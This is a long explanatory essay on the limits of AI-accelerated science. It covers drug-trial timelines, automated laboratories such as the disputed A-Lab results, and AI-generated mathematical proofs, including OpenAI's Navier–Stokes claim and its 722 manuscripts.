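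The difference is about 119 ml, but the margin of error, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is about 130 ml, so the true difference could be zero. The results suggest a standard deviation of nearly 200 ml. By the formula above, detecting a 119 ml difference reliably takes about 45 patients in each group, and this trial had 17 or 18. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, though this difference could also be due to chance. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, calls the safety profile favourable. That seems a little generous for the highest dose, which worked best.

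Insilico published these results in June 2025. Fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in phase III, two months after it had announced the trial's initiation. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. Treatment lasts this long because lung capacity declines slowly. Patients on placebo in earlier trials of other drugs lost a little over 200 ml a year, so in 12 weeks a drug could prevent only about 50 ml of decline.

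City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) says that the phase III trial should run until the end of 2029, or almost 40 months. Each patient is treated for only 12 of those months. Much of the remaining time is presumably spent recruiting the 320 patients, an average of about seven at each of the 47 centres. The trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well. Since the trial alone takes more than three years, approval looks more likely in 2030 than in 2029.

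Insilico named the drug as a candidate in February 2021, so the search for a target must have begun around the middle of 2019. Approval in 2030 would put the total at about eleven years. If the AI had done its part in an afternoon instead of 18 months, it would have shortened that total by only about a seventh. Opening more trial centres could save more time. But *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that the supply of volunteers is limited, and that more personalised treatments would split patients into ever smaller groups, making each trial harder to fill. If an AI came up with a hundred promising lung drugs, testing them all on this scale would require 32,000 patients.

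### Do drugs from AI fail less often?

AI could also save time by proposing fewer drugs that fail. The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis that ProMarket attributes to the Boston Consulting Group. Of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 (88%) succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase 2 the success rate was only about 40%.

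Sources disagree about whether 40% is better than usual. ProMarket treats it as ordinary, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current industry average of 29%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer estimate that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advance from phase 2, also compared with 29% for the industry. The data are too limited to settle the question. BioSpace mentions only ten completed trials, and four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

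*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests a reason for the gap between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, and success there depends on how well researchers understand the disease. Even the phase 1 advantage may come partly from working on easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programs have worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

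If the phase 1 and phase 2 figures held up and the phase 3 success rate stayed the same, about one in ten AI-originated drugs would pass all three phases, compared with one in sixteen by the FDA's typical figures. Companies would need fewer trials for each approved drug, but the trials would not be shorter.

Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that a team of AI agents at Stanford catalogued about 50,000 past clinical trials in less than a week. They found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and tend to be either on or off rather than partly active. An increase of that size would raise a 7.9% success rate to about 12%. The pattern comes from past trials, so it might not hold for new drugs.

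Using only information from before 2025, the agents also proposed a lung cancer drug that attacks a protein called B7-H3. In August 2025 a company's drug of the same type received a special FDA designation for promising treatments, which the Stanford team took as independent validation. But companies had been testing drugs of this type against B7-H3 in patients for years before 2025, which weakens that validation.

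No drug that AI discovered or designed has full FDA approval yet. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, which met all its main goals in two large phase 3 trials and should get an FDA decision in early 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a further trial it completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients in 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill. AI's share of the credit is disputed because the drug's discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks among other candidates, including REC-994, which its developer, Recursion, found had limited efficacy. Ren Feng, chief scientist of the AI drug developer Insilico, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

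### From 36 months to 3.6

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research as a whole. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or far higher, so they modelled two levels of AI. The first doubles the speed of all work. The second makes thinking 100 times faster and physical laboratory work 25 times faster.

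The study applied both to a hypothetical project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months and laboratory work 12, of which 3 are biological waiting that nothing can shorten. With the strongest AI the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

which is ten times faster. The waiting grows from 8% of the project to 83%, as Amdahl's law implies. The other combinations, in months, are:

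| | Laboratory work as now | 2 times faster | 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking as now** | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **2 times faster** | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **100 times faster** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Thinking a hundred times faster, with no change in the laboratory, makes the project only about three times faster.

The tenfold result depends heavily on the 3 fixed months, which are an illustrative figure. If the project also included a year-long treatment like rentosertib's, it would shrink from 48 months to 15.6, a threefold speed-up. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper end of reported speed-ups, many of which are for single tasks. In one case, software wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Some of the laboratory figures measure throughput. For example, one robot did 688 chemistry experiments in eight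 days, running up to 16 at once. The study acknowledges both problems, but it also deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could replace experiments altogether, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures, so a more capable AI might exceed the tenfold estimate.

They then surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects had taken 72 months on average, 52 of which went to thinking, writing and other desk work. The researchers mostly found the assumed speed-ups too high. All seven who answered said this about designing experiments, as did seven of eight about running experiments and seven of eight about coming up with hypotheses. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the estimate plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight found it plausible for writing manuscripts. All eight thought the scientific community's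 ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and two called it crucial.

Eight people are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, and their objections differ in strength. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, though more nurses would speed that up. Another pointed out that an experiment measuring effects after three months takes three months, which is hard to dispute. Doubts about AI's ability to form hypotheses are forecasts about AI, a subject on which biomedical researchers have no special authority.

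Those doubts also matter less than they seem to. In the strongest scenario, the project would take 5.8 months instead of 3.6 if AI made thinking only 10 times faster instead of 100. A smaller speedup in laboratory work would delay it more. If thinking were 10 times faster and physical work only twice as fast, the project would take 9.9 months.

### What the shortcuts give up

A trial can finish sooner if it measures an early biological marker, such as the size of a tumour or the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer or avoid a heart attack. This has worked well for HIV, where drugs that suppress the virus also keep patients alive. It failed for encainide and flecainide, two drugs that prevent irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats often precede sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them widely.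 When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

A marker is therefore safest to use after trials have shown that changing it changes the outcome. For example, once large trials had shown that the Covid-19 vaccines worked, regulators could authorise updated boosters based largely on the antibodies they produced, without waiting for another few hundred trial participants to fall ill. An AI could probably find better markers in existing data, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that observational records show correlations and can't by themselves establish causation.

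Challenge trials remove the wait for people to catch a disease, because doctors vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the germ. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 based on a challenge trial with fewer than 200 people, in which it was 90% effective after ten days and 80% after three months. A challenge trial of Moderna's vaccine would have taken about eight weeks, including the two doses, the 14-day wait and two weeks of observation, while phase 3 took sixteen weeks to give a result. But researchers first had to produce a suitable batch of virus and find a safe dose. British scientists began infecting volunteers with the coronavirus only in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

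A challenge trial could have saved about two months if everything had been ready beforehand. The result would have applied to healthy young adults exposed to a chosen dose of one strain of the virus. It would have provided little evidence about protection for people in their eighties, who most needed the vaccine, and none about rare side effects.

Simulated patients could in principle remove the wait, and in narrow cases they already replace some tests. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal studies of automatic insulin pumps. Blood sugar responds to insulin within hours, and researchers had detailed measurements from real patients to build the model on. Pulmonary fibrosis has neither a response that fast nor data that detailed. City News Service quotes the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt as saying that there are good computer models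 for proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients". Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter out bad candidates before a trial, not to replace the trial. A wrong simulation would then reject some good drugs, but it wouldn't put a bad one on the market, because every drug would still have to pass a trial.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have recently tried to cut the administrative part. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and use computer models and lab-grown human cells instead. That June it announced vouchers for drugs of national priority, aiming to review them in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. Saving ten months is worthwhile, but it is only a tenth of the 8.3 years that clinical development typically takes. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published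 ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which set standards for evidence from AI but don't remove any phase of testing.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one large trial plus supporting evidence would become the default, replacing the two trials the agency had traditionally expected. This reduces the number of patients and the money needed more than it saves time, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. It also leaves less certainty that a drug works. By the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two.

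The boldest change is for diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed, made and safety-tested for his particular mutation in about six months. He had a usually deadly genetic disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood. He was the first person to receive the drug, and over the following weeks he could eat more protein and needed less medication. In November the FDA's leaders described a route to approval for treatments like this, based on success in several patients in a row. This route suits diseases with a known genetic cause and a predictable course, where an improvement is hard to mistake for luck. A doctor who gave one patient rentosertib, by contrast, would have to wait months to see any effect, and even then couldn't be sure that the patient's lungs would have got worse without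 it.

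## Automated laboratories: faster experiments and the problem of reading them

Experiments in chemistry and materials science rarely depend on patients, and many take only hours. A project can still take years, partly because people have to weigh the ingredients, interpret the measurements and decide what to try next, and this work stops overnight. A self-driving laboratory gives these jobs to robots and software.

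### How the loop works

In an automated laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, software interprets the measurements, and the model uses the result to choose the next experiment. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes a platform called Ada, which looks for better thin films for solar cells. Its robots mix an ink, spread it into a film, heat it, photograph it, and measure how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. The software uses these measurements to estimate how easily charges move through the film, then picks the next recipe.

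Ada chooses by a method called Bayesian optimisation. For each untried recipe *x*, a model predicts a result μ(*x*) and how far off that prediction might be, σ(*x*). One common rule picks the recipe with the highest

score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κ × σ(*x*)

where κ sets how much the laboratory values trying something uncertain. With κ = 1, a recipe with a predicted result of 50, give or take 20, beats one with a predicted result of 60, give or take 5. It might turn out worse, but the model will learn more from it.

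Choosing recipes this way lets a laboratory skip most of them. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) describes a laboratory that searched billions of possible recipes for light-emitting crystals. The laboratory could have made only a tiny fraction of them in those 12 hours.

A loop can also shorten the tests themselves. In 2020 researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute compared 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. Running a battery until it wears out takes weeks, so they trained a model to predict its lifetime from the first hundred charges. Their search took 16 days instead of more than 500. They then checked some of the results by running batteries until they wore out.

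### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes solid compounds from powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took the lab's targets from a database of compounds predicted by calculation to be stable or nearly stable. For each target, software searched recipes from about 24,000 publications for similar compounds and proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe.

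The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. The team first reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 targets and called them novel. In the corrected paper, the team claims 36 of 57.

The A-Lab achieved this rate by heating many samples at once. Mixing the powders takes nine minutes and the X-ray scan takes eight. But the furnace takes over two hours to warm a sample gently to 300 °C and later holds it at full temperature for four hours, so each sample spends more than six hours in the furnace before it begins to cool. The A-Lab has four furnaces that hold up to eight samples each, and it runs day and night.

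When a recipe failed, the program tried ingredients at 300 degrees below the proposed temperature, then raised the temperature in steps of 100 until it made the target or reached the proposed temperature. One set of ingredients could need four furnace runs in a row. These runs showed which substances formed along the way, and if two sets of ingredients led to the same substances, the A-Lab didn't need to pursue both. This ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets. But 30 of the 36 targets came from the recipes based on published work, so learning from failures added only six.

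Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow for the A-Lab's procedure. The team reground the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which yielded two more targets. Longer heating might have produced others, but each test would have taken more time.

### What the X-rays could not settle

X-rays reflect off the layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce each other only at certain angles:

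2*d* sin θ = λ

Here *d* is the distance between layers, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With a typical wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, a peak at θ = 15° means the layers are 2.98 ångströms apart. Each compound has its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture produces several patterns on top of one another.

The A-Lab's software had to work out which compounds were in the mixture. Its designers gave it simulated patterns for known compounds with the same elements, plus one for the target, which they calculated from the predicted structure. A neural network then analysed each measured pattern 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and the most frequent answer won. Another program adjusted the proportions of the compounds, the spacing of their atoms and several other quantities to make the calculated pattern match the observed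 one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement, and it usually means minimising

Σ *w*ᵢ × (observedᵢ − calculatedᵢ)²

over all the measured angles *i*, where the weights *w*ᵢ reduce the influence of noisy points. A good fit shows that these compounds could have produced the pattern, but with so many quantities to adjust, others might fit too.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the claimed discoveries and concluded that none was new. One of their main objections was that the database assigns each metal in a compound its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, but in real samples similar metals often share these positions at random, which is called disorder. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered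 compounds that chemists already knew.

An orderly arrangement can produce extra peaks, but they may be very faint. X-rays scatter off electrons, so if two metals have *a* and *b* electrons per atom, then in the simplest case

brightness of extra peaks / brightness of ordinary peaks ≈ ((*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*))²

For manganese, with 25 electrons, and iron, with 26, the ratio is about 1 in 2,600. A quick scan of an impure powder would be very unlikely to reveal such peaks.

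In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that by "novel" they meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

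The critics and the A-Lab's team could both be right about most of the 36. The team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable when testing whether robots can make a recipe's intended product. But making a compound that chemists already knew is not a discovery. The correction gives no figure for how many of the compounds are new to science.

The correction appeared 782 days after the paper, 46 times as long as the A-Lab had spent on the experiments. The analysis itself took less time than that, since much of the delay presumably went on argument and journal procedure. The critics had posted their objections within six weeks of the paper. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review published nine days before the correction, still repeated the figure of 41 novel compounds. PubMed Central's copy of the corrected paper still has that figure in a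 summary sentence.

So the A-Lab could make samples faster than people could agree on what they were. Most of the problem was a shortage of careful thinking, which makes this weaker evidence for the slow-takeoff argument than it seems. Chemists settled 36 of the 40 claimed successes using patterns the A-Lab had already recorded, and a better search of the literature would have found many of the known compounds. An AI good at crystallography could have done both quickly. Only the four inconclusive samples clearly needed another kind of measurement. The team suggests adding electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, which would take more time per sample but could work on many samples in parallel.

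### Putting a language model in charge

The A-Lab's programs were built for one kind of chemistry. Language models can read papers, design experiments and explain results in many fields, so several groups have connected them to laboratories.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with robotic laboratories, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to lower the cost of making a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and GPT-5 interpreted the robots' measurements. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best mixture made the protein for 40% less than the previous best method. GPT-5 had already beaten that method after three rounds and about two months.

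Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures, but three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. The reactions take less than a day, so most of the wait was for other work, such as preparing the materials and getting the robots to run the protocol. People still had to help with both. Better robots could probably shorten the wait a great deal.

The measurements were also easier to interpret than the A-Lab's. The protein glows green, so a brighter mixture contains more of it. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 badly misread the results. However, the 40% saving is for one protein, and both companies had a commercial interest in reporting success.

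Google's Co-Scientist only proposes experiments, and people carry them out. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a feature in *Nature*, describes how the biochemist Anna Pertl asked it for ways to attack MYC, a protein involved in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, came up with 108 strategies and rejected 107. Her laboratory had never considered the remaining one, which was to stick certain clusters of proteins together instead of dissolving them. But Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had treated the clusters as the drug. When she later repeated the request but limited the project to the time and budget of a doctorate, Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis.

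*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) argues that AI scientists lack knowledge that human scientists seldom publish, including which recipes fail. Laboratories could help fill this gap by recording their failures. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a model trained on chemists' records of both successful and failed reactions. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people chose. Self-driving laboratories can record every failure automatically, so the shortage of data on failures should ease as they become more common.

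Few results have been tested experimentally. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

### A growing backlog of hypotheses

If AI speeds up generating ideas more than running experiments, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found signs of this. The researchers surveyed over 600 scientists and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research.

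Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the 637 people surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. He warns that the study recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI. The figures are also based on people's impressions, not on measurements of their backlogs.

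Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. For someone who saved seven hours a week, spending a quarter of them on checking would still leave over five.

The survey is weaker evidence for a limit set by physical experiments than the 44% suggests. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experimentation or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Most of the scientists surveyed were therefore held back mainly by something else.

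A backlog is also mostly a problem of throughput. If a laboratory tests its ideas in the order they arrive, a new idea waits about

number of ideas in the queue / number of tests per week

A laboratory with a hundred ideas that runs two tests a week needs 50 weeks to test them all. Robots that ran twenty tests a week would cut that to five weeks, even if each test took as long as before. Better judgment could help as much, because the laboratory could test the most promising ideas first and leave the rest. A backlog of a thousand bad ideas wouldn't slow research if an AI could recognise them as bad. Gamble reports that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though Mihai Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

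*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, an AI can compare past results with new hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so design a more informative next experiment. But *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that more capable models can also produce more interconnected material for researchers to check. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the models' ability to judge ideas improves as fast as their ability to generate them.

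### Experiments that robots cannot easily take over

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Part of the difficulty is that laboratories need robots built for their particular materials. The A-Lab handles only powders that are stable in air. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025) had to design another system to make, purify and measure tiny particles, and demonstrated it on seven materials in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*. More versatile robots would remove much of this difficulty, and AI could help design them.

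Some experiments would stay slow even with perfect robots. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, seven years after launch. More robots would only use up the sample faster, although scientists could learn more from each grain with better instruments. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean, returns every two to seven years, and nobody can produce one to test a forecast. Tomašev and colleagues add that some experiments need scarce materials such as rare earth elements, and that particle physics needs facilities that take years to build.

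Experiments that have to wait for plants to grow can be sped up, within limits. Plant breeders usually get two or three generations of wheat a year in a greenhouse, but can get up to six with 22 hours of light a day. Even at that rate, ten successive generations would take at least 20 months.

For most of chemistry and materials science, though, people could build more robots. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, because people can build more chips and data centres to run more AI agents, which can work on many questions in parallel. The same reasoning applies to laboratories, but they are harder to copy than software.

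Materials science gives a sense of how many automated laboratories might be needed. *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has identified millions of stable crystal structures, of which laboratories had made only several hundred. At the A-Lab's rate of about two targets a day, one laboratory would need around 1,300 years to make a million of them, and a thousand laboratories would need about sixteen months. If each laboratory cost $10 million, a figure assumed here only for scale, the thousand would cost $10 billion. That is about four times the $2.6 billion that Tomašev and colleagues cite as the estimated cost of bringing one new drug to market. A rich company or a government could afford that, and an AI with good judgment would not need to make all million compounds.

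Building them would also take time. If enough factories already existed, they could produce all thousand laboratories at once, perhaps within a year or two. If robots first had to build more robots, going from one laboratory to a thousand would take ten doublings. That would take five years if each doubling took six months, or ten months if each took one month. To save time, an AI would start by renting existing laboratories, as OpenAI did with Ginkgo's.

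## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require laboratory experiments, so mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to divide or furnaces to heat up. If checking a proof still takes years, the delay must have another cause.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18) of the space. Thomas Hales, an American mathematician, announced a proof in 1998, part of which he wrote with his student Samuel Ferguson. He reduced the infinitely many possible packings to about 5,000 cases and used a computer to rule out every case that might have been denser than Kepler's. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

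The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After more than four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to keep trying. The journal published a version of the proof anyway in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty. In 2003 he started a project to write the whole proof in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. He expected this to take about twenty years of work. He and about twenty collaborators finished in August 2014.

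Writing the formal proof took most of those eleven years. The largest calculation needed about 5,000 processor-hours, which is about a week on 32 processors and less time if more are used. Someone who wrote the proof faster could therefore have removed nearly all of the wait.

### What a proof checker does and doesn't check

Hales's team used two programs, HOL Light and Isabelle. Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, which works on the same principle. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if one of a few fixed rules derives it from the definitions, the axioms or something the kernel has already accepted.

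Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some *k*. If the two numbers are *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, the proof must supply the new *k*, which is *a* + *b*, and then show that

(*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*)

Lean requires a rule for every rearrangement, even one that a textbook writer would call obvious. An author who wants to postpone a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete.

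The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how many failed attempts came before it. An AI can therefore search in ways nobody understands and still produce a proof that people can trust.

People still have to read the statement, because Lean can't check whether it expresses what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, and it defines 2 − 3 as 0. The usual rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is then false for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no even prime is greater than 2. An author who accidentally assumed two contradictory things could prove anything from them.

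Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a collection of ten results in August 2026, with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Scientific American reported that experts who read the collection over the following days found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The theorems could still be true, but OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

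### Navier–Stokes: 105 hours and a loophole

A month later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

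About 10,000 AI agents found the Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, for a total of about four and a half days, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) summarises the theorem: for any viscosity, some smooth force acting in a limited region can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1, while the fluid's energy stays finite.

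Finding a force that produces a given smooth flow is easy. You choose the flow first and let f be whatever is needed to balance the equation. The hard part is keeping the force smooth at the very moment the flow breaks down. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, construct a collapsing vortex that satisfies the equations except for an error. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), they add small, rapid pulses whose average effect cancels most of that error. The pulses leave a smaller error, further corrections shrink it again, and so on. What remains is smooth even at time 1, so it can serve as the force. The top speed grows at least as fast as

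*c* × (1 − *t*)^(−(1+δ)/2)

where *c* is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, this minimum speed rises slightly more than tenfold.

Proving any one of four statements solves the official Clay problem, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that OpenAI claims to have proved the two that allow an outside force. Most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without such a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem for the equations still open. On 17 September, nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the case without a force.

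A proof checker could not have caught this, because the official wording itself differed from the question people cared about, and a formal statement can match that wording perfectly. But experts noticed the problem quickly, without needing an experiment.

Confirming the proof itself has taken longer. As of 12 September, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* reported no refereed independent verification. The most substantial reading since then is probably by Lei and Ren, who rewrote the argument for human readers in two preprints, released in September and November and totalling more than 280 pages. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original contribution, though they changed some steps and added a clearer model of the vortex's core. The readable account took roughly two months, compared with 17 hours for the Lean version. OpenAI has said it won't claim the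 prize.

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on related problems with AI agents for about a year. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that by mid-August they had similar breakdowns for two other systems of fluid equations. They checked the proofs in Lean and posted them on 7 September, one day before OpenAI's announcement. They held back another result, for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because they hadn't finished verifying it. They also accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking can therefore delay publication by weeks even with help from AI.

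### The 722 manuscripts

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. This was far more than any group of experts could quickly read. An average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

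These numbers don't give a success rate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved easier problems too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Publishing them would show how far to trust the model on the next problem.

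By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results were published without full verification. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things, but by either figure, no computer has fully checked the proofs for a large share of the results.

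OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits experts. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 of the 722, or about 2%, but this is a minimum because most of the manuscripts had had few outside readers.

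One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, which shows the danger of relying on unchecked results. It could have affected thirty if the model had kept using those results in new papers. But finding and withdrawing the three took only a day, whereas engineers who had built a machine using a wrong measurement might have had to build another one.

Outside confirmation has been slow. The release includes claims about famous problems, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. When OpenAI published these claims, mathematicians had confirmed none of them, and the independent advisory group it consulted had not endorsed them. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

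Many are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten in Chile was more positive about the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes how the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the headline results and was told it was a serious hallucination. That answer is little evidence of whether the result is true, but it suggests that asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for checking the proof.

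### Records that a computer can check exactly

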